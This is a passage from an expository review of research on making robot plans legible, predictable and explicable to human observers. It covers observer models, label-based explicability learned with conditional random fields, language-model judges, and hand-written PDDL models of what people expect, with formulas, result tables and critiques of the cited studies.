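Finally, people can do only so much planning in their heads. They can see that a path is roughly straight without comparing alternatives, but a robot with five places to visit can visit them in 120 different orders, and one with ten places in more than 3.6 million. Chakraborti and colleagues think that a motion planner can reasonably assume an observer who considers the few best options. For tasks with many combinations of actions, they are less sure what people calculate, and suggest modelling an observer who looks only a limited number of steps ahead. They found surprisingly little work on this. Almost all the planners they surveyed assumed a perfectly rational observer, whom they call "(super-)human".

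The calculation can be too much for the robot as well. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein (2024) consider a robot that can influence an observer's beliefs through its actions and messages. They prove that finding the best behaviour is intractable in the worst case, because those beliefs depend on everything that has happened so far. If the robot doesn't know what the observer believes at the start, it may also have to consider a very large number of possible mental models.

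### Plans that reveal their own ending

Not all of these difficulties seem to apply to every task, because one planner that used the efficiency rule for tasks did well with people. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues describe this planner, which looks for plans whose first few actions let an observer work out the rest.

The observer knows the starting state $S$ and the overall goal $G$, such as clearing every object from a table, but not the order in which the robot will do things. A plan $a$ consists of the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$. Its $t$-predictability is the probability that an observer who has seen the first $t$ actions will correctly infer all the others:

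$$P_t(a) = P(a_{t+1},\dots,a_T \mid S,G,a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

To calculate this, Fisac and colleagues assume a noisily rational robot, as Dragan and colleagues did for motion. If the cost of a plan is the sum of its actions' costs, the formula becomes

$$P_t(a)=\frac{\exp(-\beta\,c(a_{t+1:T}))}{\sum_{\tilde a_{t+1:T}}\exp(-\beta\,c(\tilde a_{t+1:T}))}.$$

Here $c(a_{t+1:T})$ is the cost of the remaining actions, and the sum runs over every way of finishing the task from the robot's current state. The parameter $\beta$ measures how strongly the observer expects efficiency. When $\beta$ is zero, the observer considers all endings equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the observer approaches certainty that the robot will choose the lowest-cost one.

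Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the robot can start with either of two targets. If it starts with the nearer one, there are two good ways to finish, with costs of 10 and 10.5. The lower-cost way has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 0.62. If it starts with the farther one, the two best ways to finish have costs of 10 and 14, and the lower-cost way has a probability of 0.98. A robot planning for an observer who will see one action should therefore start with the farther target.

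The extra distance to that target doesn't matter because, as in the motion formula, the effort spent on actions the observer has already seen cancels out. A planner that maximises $P_2$ will waste any amount of effort on its first two actions if this makes the rest of the plan slightly clearer. When $t=0$, nothing cancels, and the most predictable plan is the one that requires the least effort.

The sum over all endings soon becomes too long to calculate, so Fisac and colleagues also tried including only the two most efficient endings. In tests on 270 random layouts of targets, this shortcut chose the same plan as the exact calculation in 242 layouts when the observer would see one action, and in 263 when they would see two. Where the choices differed, the shortcut's plan was on average 99% as predictable as the best one.

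They then recruited 242 people to test the planner online, and analysed the answers of the 200 who passed the attention checks. Each screen showed five or six targets and a robot that had to visit them all. One of the three robots took the shortest route, and the other two followed plans optimised for $t=1$ or $t=2$. Depending on their group, participants saw the robot visit zero, one or two targets, and then clicked on the rest in the order they expected the robot to visit them.

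Across layouts and conditions, the calculated probability of a correct prediction correlated closely with how often people predicted correctly ($r = 0.87$). People who had seen no targets did best with the shortest route, and those who had seen one did best with the plan for $t=1$. After two targets, people predicted the plan for $t=2$ more accurately than the shortest route, but they didn't predict it significantly more accurately than the plan for $t=1$ or prefer it to that plan. One participant complained that the robot "mostly starts out in the worst way", which the cancellation in the formula allows. Fisac and colleagues suggest optimising for several values of $t$ at once, including $t=0$.

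In a second study, 14 people worked with a real robot that had to visit five targets projected on the floor. Using a phone, each person steered a small toy robot to the third, fourth and fifth targets to disable a sensor before the larger robot arrived. To succeed, they had to anticipate the order of the larger robot's visits. They completed significantly more trials when the larger robot followed the plan for $t=1$ than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with it.

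These results show that the efficiency rule can work for choosing a sequence of actions, but the task left little room for the disagreements described above. The cost function was the distance travelled, which everyone could see on the screen or floor. The robot could visit the targets in any order without doing damage, so participants didn't need to know any preconditions. Fisac and colleagues had also in effect taught the online participants the cost function beforehand, by having them practise finding the quickest route themselves, with a small bonus for good routes.

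The online study also used the layouts on which the theory predicted the greatest improvement, so its results are weak evidence of how much the method would help on an ordinary layout. The second study used a balanced mix of layouts, some on which online participants had done better with one robot and some with the other. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only route-planning problems, and that $\beta$ probably falls as tasks get harder. Chakraborti and colleagues classify this work as motion or "semi-task" planning.

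The method has a direct equivalent in motion. A robot that can reach its goal through either of two passages should choose the narrower one. It can't deviate much once inside, so the observer can predict the rest of its path more accurately.

### Planning for an observer who reasons in a known way

In Fisac and colleagues' task, the goal was known. In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) studied general task plans, with preconditions and effects, where an observer has to work out the goal from the robot's actions. They assume that the observer and the robot have the same model of those actions. They argue that this kind of communication requires the two sides to agree only on what counts as natural behaviour, not on a code. They cite experiments by Warneken and colleagues in which an adult holding an object repeatedly bumped into a closed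 cupboard, and toddlers too young to understand an explanation could still tell what the adult wanted.

In the main example, a robot has to stack lettered blocks to spell BASH, and the observer knows that the word will be either BASH or HABS. The quickest way to build either word begins by moving the H to the table, so that move doesn't show which word the robot is building. The robot picks up the S instead, because only an efficient plan for BASH would begin that way, and then builds ASH on top of the B. This makes the goal clear, although the robot will have to take the stack apart again. If the observer still seems unconvinced, the robot can remove the A and put it back. The planner doesn't require the robot to make any progress towards its goal until it has communicated that goal.

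The robot has made its goal clear once the observer's probability for the true goal exceeds that for any other goal by at least $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of possible goals. With two goals, the true one needs a probability of at least 0.75. Until then, the planner searches for actions that bring the observer close to certainty as early as possible.

To predict those beliefs, the robot needs to know how the observer draws conclusions. MacNally and colleagues call an assumption about this a stereotype, and they tested three. A strict observer rules out every goal for which the robot has wasted any effort. A more tolerant observer compares the cheapest plan for a goal that includes the observed actions $O$ with the cheapest plan that doesn't:

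$$P(O\mid G)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\beta\,[c(G,O)-c(G,\bar O)]\big)}.$$

The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign. That would make wasteful behaviour more convincing, which contradicts the paper's own explanation. The last kind of observer ignores cost and looks for landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. They favour the goals for which they have seen the largest proportion of landmarks, and give less weight to landmarks that many goals share.

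MacNally and colleagues simulated all three observers in nine domains. They compared their transparent planner with LAMA, a standard planner that only tries to reach the goal. The table shows the average number of actions the transparent planner needed to convince the observer, as a fraction of LAMA's. Numbers below 1 mean that it needed fewer actions than LAMA.

| Domain | Tolerant observer | Strict observer | Landmark observer |
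|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Blocks | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Campus | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.34 |
| Rover | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.78 |
| Intrusion detection | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.92 |

The planner always chose its actions with an approximation of the tolerant observer's formula. This worked well for both the tolerant observer and the strict one, who also reasons from costs. For the observer who counted landmarks, it was often worse than using LAMA, which makes no effort to communicate. In the intrusion-detection problems, the planner convinced this observer sooner than LAMA in 3 of 23 cases and later in 17. The planner tended to put off actions that were necessary for its goal but didn't single that goal out, while LAMA's search method favours landmarks.

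In these tests the robot and the observer agreed about every precondition and effect, and every action cost the same. Even with that agreement, the robot has to be right about how the observer interprets what they see, and a wrong guess can cancel the benefit or reverse it. These results don't show which stereotype is closest to a real person, because all the observers were computer programs. MacNally and colleagues left tests with people to future work, including whether someone who knows that the robot is trying to communicate will interpret its actions differently.

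### Allowing for a mistaken observer

Persiani and Hellström object that this kind of planner uses the same model for the robot and the observer. Their method lets the two models differ. A function $T$ translates the robot's planning problem into the problem as the observer sees it, which may have different actions, facts or goals. The robot plans with its own model and uses the translated one to evaluate how legible its plans are.

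One example is a rescue robot that searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a map. The map shows no obstacles, but the robot detects some with its sensors. It assumes that the commander thinks it can move freely and might be heading for any of the rooms. The most legible route avoids rooms other than its destination as much as possible. This route crosses obstacles that the commander doesn't know about, so it is harder for the robot than it looks on the map.

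To judge how well a plan $\pi$ fits a goal $g$, Persiani and Hellström take the cost of the best plan for $g$ and divide it by the cost of the best plan for $g$ that includes the observed actions:

$$R(\pi,g)=\frac{\text{cost of the best plan for } g}{\text{cost of the best plan for } g \text{ that includes } \pi}, \qquad P(\pi\mid g)\propto \exp\!\left(\frac{R(\pi,g)}{\tau}\right).$$

The number $\tau$ controls how much efficiency matters to the observer. Because $R$ is a ratio, the same waste lowers it less in a long task. Two unnecessary steps reduce $R$ to 0.67 if the best plan has four steps, but only to 0.91 if it has twenty. In Dragan and colleagues' motion formula, two wasted units have the same effect however long the motion is.

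The method can use an existing planner to generate a varied set of plans for the true goal, up to 200 in the tests. The robot translates each plan with $T$, calculates after each step how clearly the observer could identify the goal, and averages the results to get the plan's legibility. It then chooses the plan with the highest legibility after subtracting $\gamma$ times the plan's cost in its own model. This penalty keeps the robot from choosing a plan that is too inefficient for the sake of clarity.

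The experiment used nine standard domains, with ten problems in each and four possible goals per problem. The table compares the chosen plans with the most efficient ones, for a simulated observer who sees every action in full.

| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Cost, no penalty | Legibility, $\gamma = 0.01$ | Cost, $\gamma = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | × 3.08 | × 3.21 | × 1.43 | × 1.17 |
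| Blocks | × 2.44 | × 6.24 | × 1.24 | × 2.54 |
| Kitchen | × 1.43 | × 1.26 | × 1.16 | × 1.11 |
| Grid | × 1.03 | × 1.35 | × 1.00 | × 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |

Without the penalty, plans for the blocks had more than six times the minimum cost, because the robot could keep making its goal clearer by repeating actions. In the intrusion-detection problems, it found no plan clearer than the lowest-cost one.

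Persiani and Hellström also simulated observers who missed some of what the robot did, by randomly removing up to 80% of the actions and their details. In logistics, the improvement in legibility shrank from 3.08 to 1.15 times as more was removed. In intrusion detection, the improvement grew slightly, to between 1.1 and 1.2 times. They conclude that the method's performance in a new domain is hard to predict.

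These simulated observers knew less than the robot, but none of them held false beliefs, such as that a worn motor was sound or that breaking a bulb was unthinkable. The method also requires every plan in the robot's model to have exactly one valid counterpart in the observer's model. This excludes the case of the robot that stood at the window to block the sun, because the observer didn't know it could do that.

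Most importantly, the robot must already have $T$. In the bright room, $T$ would have to replace the robot's costs with the observer's, which the method can't discover. Persiani and Hellström acknowledge that when the two models really differ, the robot would first need to learn the difference. They too leave tests with people for future work.

### A difference of degree

The efficiency rule worked in Fisac and colleagues' experiments because people could see how efficient each option was and the robot could do nothing surprising. Those conditions are common in motion planning and less common in task planning, but neither guarantees them. Chakraborti and colleagues note in a footnote that when an arm has many joints and moves in complicated ways, planners may still need a model of what observers expect. In one small example, five people gave five different accounts of how the robot HERB would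 reach for an object.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, found that people predicted a robot arm's movements significantly better after watching it for a while. The benefit depended on how natural the movement was, so they recommend combining familiarization with better motion. The improvement suggests that people don't all start with an accurate model of how arms move.

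A robot can also try to learn the observer's model of motion. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, note that researchers usually write these models by hand, and that such models may be too simple for complex surroundings. They replace the fixed cost with a neural network $V$, which scores each point $r$ on a trajectory $\xi$ by its position relative to a possible goal $g_i$. The scores along the trajectory add up to a total for each goal, and the totals determine the probabilities:

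$$s_i=\int_{\xi} V(r-g_i)\,dt,\qquad P(g_i\mid \xi)=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}.$$

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match a set of labels. The labels could be the proportions of people who guess each goal after watching the movement. Researchers often collect this data anyway when they test a planner.

In their experiments, however, Wallkötter and colleagues used four existing formulas, including those of Dragan and colleagues and of Nikolaidis and colleagues, to label the movements of a simulated arm reaching for cubes on a table. The network reproduced the formulas closely, even when the number or position of the cubes changed, and needed less data than another learning method. The experiments show that one network can represent several different observers, but they do not yet show that it can learn what real people expect. Some expectations would also be hard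 for it to represent. For example, a score that depends only on the position relative to one goal cannot account for another object that HERB might knock over.

Some tasks, however, come with expectations that most people share. Kulkarni and colleagues say that tasks in general have no common model, but that people usually have clear expectations of how to do things in factories, households and planned missions. In those settings, a designer can write the observer's model from the relevant norms or protocols. They add that most products on the market already contain some assumptions about what users expect.

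Even in driving, which has more explicit rules than most activities, people disagree about some of what a self-driving car should do. When Kulkarni and colleagues asked 20 licensed drivers, all of them wanted the car to signal before changing lanes, and 18 wanted it to signal for turns at a four-way stop. But 11 said it shouldn't signal when it starts to drift from the centre of its lane. The drivers were similarly divided on whether it should always move over for a parked emergency vehicle or only when possible. The researchers left both questions out of the observer's model because people would disagree about whether the behaviour was sensible.

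## Can a robot learn which actions make sense to people without modelling their beliefs?

When a task has no well-known norms, someone usually has to find out what the observer believes. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by having their robot learn from examples which of its actions people can make sense of. The robot then prefers plans made up of such actions. It doesn't try to discover whether the observer is wrong about a motor or has never thought of some action.

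Sreedharan and colleagues call this approach "model-free" because a labelling model replaces the mental model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that people's feedback probably reflects how much they can work out in their heads. A robot that learns from this feedback would therefore pick up those limits without anyone having to describe them, which is an advantage over most explicit models of the observer.

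### Labels instead of plan distance

Ideally, the robot would look for the plan $\pi$ that minimises

$$\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha\, D(\pi, \pi'),$$

where $\pi'$ is the plan the observer expects, $D$ is the plan distance, and $\alpha$ sets how much extra cost the robot should accept to get closer to that plan. The robot can calculate the cost but not the distance, because it can't see the mental model that $\pi'$ comes from.

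Zhang and colleagues therefore make use of their assumption that people divide a plan into subtasks, and estimate the distance from the way a person would label the robot's actions. The designer lists the subtasks for a domain, and the person labels each action with those it seems to serve. An action can have several labels, or none if the person can't see what it is for. The distance becomes

$$D(\pi,\pi') \approx F(L^*(\pi)),$$

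where $L^*$ is the person's way of labelling plans and $F$ turns the labels into a number. For a plan with $N$ actions, the explicability score is the share of actions that have a label:

$$\text{explicability}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[L(a_i)\neq\emptyset].$$

The term in the sum is 1 if action $a_i$ has a label and 0 if it doesn't. Because a higher score is better, the robot can't add the score to the cost and minimise the total. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest using the share of actions without a label instead.

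The robot can darken the room by standing in the sun, at a cost of 3. If the observer can label the drive to the window but not the standing, half the actions in this plan have no label. Using the light switch costs 6, and the observer can label both actions. The robot will choose the switch over standing in the sun if 6 is less than $3 + 0.5\alpha$, so $\alpha$ must be greater than 6. It will never choose the blinds, which cost 7 and make no more sense than the switch, even though they were the lowest-cost option in this observer's mental model. The method searches for a low-cost plan that makes sense, which may not be the plan the observer thought most likely.

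The person labels the robot's actions rather than demonstrating the task. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues explain in *Plan Explicability for Robot Task Planning* that demonstrations would teach the robot how people behave, which may not be how they expect a robot to behave.

### A rover's plan, label by label

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the labels with a rover that has to put a box in a storage area and observe two locations, on a grid of nine locations numbered 0 to 8. The possible labels are "collect", "store" and "observe". The observer sees one action at a time and gives each two labels, one for the subtask it serves and one for the subtask that will probably come next. The rover starts at location 5. A box is at 4, the storage area is at 3, and one of the locations to observe is 0.

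| Step | What the rover does | Subtask now | Subtask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has not moved yet | start | collect |
| 1 | Drives from 5 to 4 | collect | store |
| 2 | Loads the box | collect | store |
| 3 | Drives from 4 to 1 | observe | store |
| 4 | Drives from 1 back to 4 | none | none |

The observer expected the first two actions. Once the box is loaded, the storage area is the nearest place of interest, so the drive to location 1 surprises the observer. The observer can still explain it, because the rover might be on its way to observe location 0. Then the rover turns back without observing anything, and the observer can't think of a reason. Three of the four actions have a label, so the explicability score so far is 0.75.

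Suppose the rover now completes its plan by storing the box in two actions and making its observations in five, and the observer can label all seven. The score rises to 10/11, or 0.91, even though the drive is still pointless. Zhang and colleagues think a robot could rarely raise its score by padding its plan with extra actions, because an action's label depends on its context and people would not find a purpose for superfluous actions.

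The second column of labels gives the predictability score:

$$\text{predictability}(\pi)=\frac{\text{steps at which the observer correctly predicts the next subtask}}{N+1}.$$

The total is $N+1$ because it includes the starting step. A prediction is correct if it matches the label of the next action whose label differs from the current one. Leaving the next subtask blank is also correct if the observer leaves it blank for the rest of the plan, as they would during the final subtask. A step counts only if the observer gave it exactly one current label.

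In the completed example, the observer is right at the start and wrong at steps 1 to 4. They are right for the last seven steps if they predict "observe" while the rover stores the box and then leave the next subtask blank. This gives a score of 8/12, or 0.67. Step 3 counts as wrong, even though the rover later stores the box, because the action right after it has no label.

### How the robot learns the labels

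The robot has to predict labels for plans that nobody has seen. Zhang and colleagues use a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels a whole sequence together instead of one item at a time. Such models are also used in information extraction, for example to mark which words at the top of a scientific paper are authors' names. The simplest version, a linear chain, gives a sequence of labels $L=(l_0,\dots,l_N)$ for a plan $\pi$ the probability

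$$P(L\mid\pi)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_t \Psi_t(l_t,l_{t-1},\pi).$$

Each factor $\Psi_t$ is a positive number that is larger when a label fits its step and the previous label better. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities of all possible labellings add up to one. If a plan had only three possible labellings, and their factors multiplied to 6, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training adjusts the factors so that the labels people gave become probable.

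The features of a step are the action's description and the facts that are true after it. For the rover's first drive, they include "navigate", the rover's position at 4, the boxes at 2 and 4, and the storage area at 3. In the earlier version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues also suggest using features of the robot's movement and its effect on people. For example, an observer might think that a robot crossing a river is swimming or pedalling, depending on how it moves. The experiments used only the plan's features.

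In a linear chain, each label is directly connected only to its neighbours. The model therefore cannot directly represent the rover's back-and-forth movement, which made its fourth action look pointless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect better results from models with more connections.

### Choosing a plan or building one

The robot can use the trained model in two ways. The simpler way is to generate a set of candidate plans, such as all plans whose cost is within a given margin of the minimum, then predict their labels and pick the plan with the best score. This works only if the set includes a good plan.

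The robot can also use the predicted labels while it builds the plan. Zhang and colleagues adapt FastForward, a planner that estimates how far each state is from the goal by solving an easier version of the problem. In this version, actions have no delete effects, so a rover that has driven somewhere still counts as being where it was before. The solution, called a "relaxed plan", may not work in reality but is quick to find.

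For each possible next state, the adapted planner appends the relaxed plan to the actions chosen so far. It predicts labels for the whole sequence, calculates the scores, and combines them with the usual estimate of remaining cost. If the best next state improves on the best estimate so far, the planner moves there and discards the alternatives. Otherwise, it keeps them all and searches further. The facts that will be true during the relaxed plan are uncertain, so the labelling model uses only the action descriptions for that part.

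Zhang and colleagues don't specify how to combine the scores with the cost. Zakershahrak, Sonawane and colleagues, in *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, give a formula that simplifies to

$$h = r\,(1+u),$$

where $r$ is the number of actions in the relaxed plan and $u$ is the number of actions without a label in the whole sequence. With six actions to go, one puzzling action raises the estimate from 6 to 12. Because the formula counts puzzling actions and doesn't use their share, adding more actions can't dilute them. But the penalty also shrinks as the robot approaches the goal, and disappears once it gets there.

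### Tests with a simulated observer

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on rovers in a 4 × 4 grid. They made the rovers behave oddly by giving them extra locations to visit that the observer didn't know about. A program labelled the actions. If an action didn't shorten the shortest remaining plan for the goal the observer knew about, the program left it unlabelled. Otherwise, it chose a label based on the nearest target.

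After training on 1,000 plans with up to three hidden goals, the model predicted labels for 100 new plans with up to six. The predicted scores were mostly between 50% and 150% of the true scores. This is a wide range, since a plan with a true score of 0.6 could get anything from 0.3 to 0.9. Accuracy changed little as the number of hidden goals grew.

Even rough predictions can be good enough to pick out the better plans. In a second test, the robot chose from 20 candidate plans for each of 50 goals at each of six levels of difficulty. Its choices were significantly more explicable than random ones, except when the rover had at most one hidden goal. They were significantly more predictable at only three of the six levels, even though random choice is an easy standard to beat.

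The last simulated test compared the adapted planner with ordinary FastForward on problems where FastForward's predicted explicability was below 0.85. Guiding the search by explicability improved the explicability score in all trials, and guiding it by predictability improved both the explicability and predictability scores. In the six trials guided by predictability, plans were between 0.4% and 11.6% longer on average. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase as about 10%, but their figures give 6.5% overall.

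The simulated observer was in effect still using the efficiency rule. It accepted an action if the action brought the rover closer to the known goal, and it was wrong only about where else the rover had to go. The tests show that the model can partly reproduce such an observer's labels, but not that it can learn expectations that have little to do with efficiency, such as that a robot shouldn't break things.

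### Building towers in front of people

In the test with people, a robot arm built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but people couldn't tell them apart from the light ones. In one problem, the plan that took the least effort was to leave a heavy block where it was and stack two light ones on top of it. Moving the heavy block made more sense to observers.

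The training data came from 23 problems with towers three blocks high, each with a hand-labelled plan. Zhang and colleagues expanded them to about 15,000 samples by renaming the blocks. Renaming stops the model from learning that "block A" is special, but it doesn't add any new ways to build a tower. They then created eight new problems with towers of three to five blocks. For each problem, they recorded videos of the robot carrying out the optimal plan and the adapted planner's plan. Thirteen people recruited on campus labelled all the plans and rated how comprehensible each was, from 1 to 10.

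| | Cheapest plan | Adapted planner's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that people labelled | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Average explicability score | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Average rating | 6.92 | 9.65 |

The differences in scores and ratings were statistically significant (p < 0.001). So a model trained on only 23 distinct plans helped the robot find better plans for towers taller than any in the training data.

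It is less clear how much better the plans would be in general, because Zhang and colleagues chose test problems where a plan was likely to look odd. In the training set, the most efficient plan was also the most explicable in 19 of 23 problems, so the average improvement would probably be much smaller on an ordinary selection of towers.

The only label was "building tower", so labelling was a yes-or-no question. The study therefore didn't test whether the model can tell several subtasks apart, and with one subtask there is no next one to predict. Zhang and colleagues left predictability out because they had few participants, and expected their conclusions to carry over to it because the two scores are related by definition.

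They also found that people's labels agreed fairly well with their overall ratings, and concluded that the score captures how people interpret plans. But the same people gave both, one right after the other, and someone who had just failed to find a purpose for several actions would be unlikely to rate the plan a 10. The paper doesn't compare the model's predicted label for each action with the participants' labels, so the evidence that the model predicts people's labels accurately is indirect.

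### Understanding an action without having expected it

Chakraborti and colleagues' more basic objection is that a person can say what each action is for without having expected the plan. At the rover's third step, for example, the observer wrongly predicted that it would store the box. They found a purpose for the detour afterwards, so that step counts towards explicability as much as the actions they had expected.

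The bright room is a more serious case. If a robot breaks the light bulbs, anyone can see that the purpose is to darken the room. An observer who labels actions by their purpose would have to give that plan a perfect score, although Zhang and colleagues used it as an example of a plan people wouldn't expect.

The answer depends partly on what "explicable" should mean. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) describes an observer who considers several possible models of the robot, plus the possibility that none of them is right. Behaviour is explicable if at least one of the models could explain it. On this view, the rover's detour was explicable even though the observer had predicted something else. The behaviour with the bulbs is harder to call explicable, because an observer might well conclude that no model they had in mind would produce it,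 even though its purpose is obvious.

Zhang and colleagues' predictability score does measure expectations, but only about which subtask comes next. In the rover example, the observer's wrong predictions lower the score at steps 1 and 2. If a person expects the robot to darken the room and it does so by breaking the bulbs, the prediction still counts as correct, so the surprising method doesn't lower the score.

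The designer can also ask people whether each action made sense, without mentioning subtasks, as Zakershahrak and colleagues did. This lets people object to an action even when they understand its purpose. But they may also object because they would have preferred something else, so their answers could mix up preferences and expectations.

A survey in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) suggests that people are more likely to want an explanation when a robot's action surprises them, even if they know its goal. In one of its kitchen scenarios, a person asks a robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table but goes to the dishwasher first, because it can't open the door with its hands full. The order is unexpected, even though it's easy to guess what opening a dishwasher has to do with loading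 it. Across all scenarios, each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale more than tripled the odds that a person wanted an explanation.

The 33 participants, all from academic institutions, also rated possible explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave only the robot's overall goal averaged 1.59, while those that gave the circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38. A goal such as "clean the kitchen" is less specific than a subtask label, and the participants didn't label any actions, so the survey can't show how often people are surprised by actions they could label.

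Wang and colleagues also propose a simpler way to predict what will surprise a person. The robot keeps a list of the actions that a person expects to follow each action. If its next action isn't on the list, it explains the action and adds it. The robot can keep a separate list for each person. It can start with common pairs, such as opening a door and going through it, or start with nothing and explain every action the first time. This models expectation more directly than a purpose label does. But the list depends only on the previous action, so it can't represent that driving to the dishwasher is expected only when the robot is carrying cups. The method also treats a step as expected after a single observation.

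### Other models for the same job

Zakershahrak and colleagues applied the labelling method to a person and a robot working together. In a simulated disaster, the person tells the robot which room to search next, using a floor plan that doesn't show new obstacles. The robot sometimes has to take detours that look odd on the floor plan. The training data were 34 recorded runs, with a thousand renamed copies for each of the 16 problems. If the person does something the robot didn't predict, the robot makes a new plan that accounts for everything done so far.

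Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019), in a short paper with the same title, report results for four new maps. On average, 82.0% of the actions in the explicable plans made sense, compared with 67.2% for ordinary FastForward and 81.1% when people worked with a robot that used FastForward. On two of the maps, the two planners had the same score. The percentages count every human action as making sense, which Zakershahrak and Zhang admit is debatable. They left it to later studies to test whether explicable plans improve teamwork.

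People sometimes change their minds about earlier actions, which a linear chain can't represent well. Gong and Zhang, in *Behavior Explanation as Intention Signaling in Human-Robot Teaming*, give the example of a robot that has to make coffee but first drives to a locker in the living room. This looks wrong until it comes back with the coffee maker. They use a skip-chain conditional random field, which adds factors for pairs of labels that may be far apart:

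$$P(L\mid\pi)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_t\Psi_t(l_t,l_{t-1},\pi)\prod_{(u,v)\in C}\Psi_{uv}(l_u,l_v,\pi).$$

Each pair in $C$ links a puzzling action to another step that might give it meaning. The distance between the two steps is one of the features, because people can remember only a limited amount of what they have seen. When a person changes a label, the training data include both the old label and the new one.

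Gong and Zhang use the model to decide when the robot should speak and what it should say. Their method evaluates each moment before the puzzling action and each set of subtasks the robot could announce, then chooses the combination that makes the person most likely to be able to label all the remaining actions. The robot in the coffee example might say it is going to fetch the coffee maker. The robot can keep its most efficient plan, and participants on Mechanical Turk criticised its behaviour less when it announced its intentions. A labelling model can also learn how an explanation changes people's labels.

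Sreedharan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks and transformers as possible replacements for conditional random fields, since both can learn to turn one sequence into another. *Explicable Policy Search* replaces labels with a reward function learned from people's feedback on the robot's behaviour, and adds it to the robot's own reward. This method also works for continuous movement and for actions with uncertain results. Hanni, Zhang and Montaño (2025) use a similar approach to find behaviour that is both safe and expected, with a car merging into traffic as an example.

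A robot could also ask a large language model whether a person would find its plan explicable, without needing training examples of its own. Verma and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 20 written situations, five for each of four kinds of behaviour. A statistical test found no difference between the performance of GPT-4 and that of 100 people. This result didn't hold after small changes to the text. Adding irrelevant information lowered GPT-4's accuracy for all four kinds of behaviour. When a sentence said that the observer couldn't see the robot, the right answer was "can't say", and GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 situations. In a similar test with a blurred video of a real robot, 75% of people answered correctly.

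Newer language models may well do better on such questions. But at least one of the prompts about explicability also gave GPT-4 the route the observer expected and the obstacles they didn't know about. A robot would have to learn both before it could use the same prompt.

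## Can the person's model be written down and compared with the robot's plan?

A designer could write the expected route and the unknown obstacles into a second planning model, alongside the robot's own. Kulkarni and colleagues do this with two PDDL models, which can differ in any action's preconditions, effects or cost. An ordinary planner uses the second model to produce the plans that the observer expects, and the robot looks for a plan close to them.

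Zhang and colleagues also wanted a low-cost plan close to the expected one, but they estimated closeness from people's labels and never produced an expected plan. Kulkarni and colleagues have an expected plan, so they need to measure how much the robot's plan differs from it. They calculate three distances between the plans and learn from people's ratings how these relate to what observers find sensible, rather than assuming they know which differences matter to people.

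### Writing the observer's model

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a designer may have such a model from the start even without household or factory norms to draw on. In a search-and-rescue mission, the person and the robot may begin with the same model, but the robot's model changes as its sensors collect information the person doesn't have. The robot could then use the original model as an estimate of what the person still believes.

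For the self-driving car, Kulkarni and colleagues used their survey of 20 licensed drivers. It had eight questions, and without the two that divided the drivers, six remained:

| What the car should do | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre of its lane unless changing lanes | 16 | 4 |
| Signal before changing lanes | 20 | 0 |
| Signal for turns at a four-way stop | 18 | 2 |
| Slow down when it drifts from the centre | 15 | 5 |
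| Slow down for an obstacle ahead | 17 | 3 |
| At a four-way stop, wait until the intersection is clear, even if it is the car's turn | 15 | 5 |

The modeller then turned the majority's answers into PDDL. For example, most drivers wanted the car to stay in the centre, so the modeller added preconditions to the observer's model that prevented the car from accelerating or slowing down while it was moving sideways.

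At least three quarters of the drivers supported each majority answer, but far fewer may have agreed with all six. The 20 drivers cast 19 minority votes in total, so between 5 and 19 of them disagreed with at least one majority answer. If their answers to different questions were unrelated, only about a third of them would have agreed with all six ($0.80 \times 1 \times 0.90 \times 0.75 \times 0.85 \times 0.75 = 0.34$). The model may therefore describe a driver unlike most of the participants. Counting each question separately also hides which answers go together. If the drivers split into a cautious group and a less cautious one, each might need its own model.

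The published account of the last question is inconsistent. In the table of votes, 15 drivers wanted the car to wait until the intersection was clear, but according to the text, the drivers preferred the car to go when its turn came. The observer's model follows the text, so either the votes in the table are reversed or the model contains the minority's rule.

This question also led Kulkarni and colleagues to change the robot's own model, because writing down an expectation doesn't help if the robot has no action that meets it. The car originally had to complete several waiting steps at a stop sign, so it couldn't set off as soon as observers expected. The researchers gave it two versions of the actions for leaving the stop sign, with different costs, so that it could also behave as expected.

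Their second study, with a delivery robot, had no questionnaire. An expert wrote both models, basing the person's model on what people usually expect of robots with a similar shape. Nobody checked the person's model against the beliefs of the people who later rated the robot, so the ratings are the only evidence of how well it fitted them.

### Three distances between plans

The three distances come from *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, in which Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007) sought to generate several plans that differed from each other. In an extended version, *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011) reasoned that if a user's preferences are unknown, a varied selection is more likely to include a plan the user likes. Kulkarni and colleagues instead use the distances to find plans that differ little from the expected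 one.

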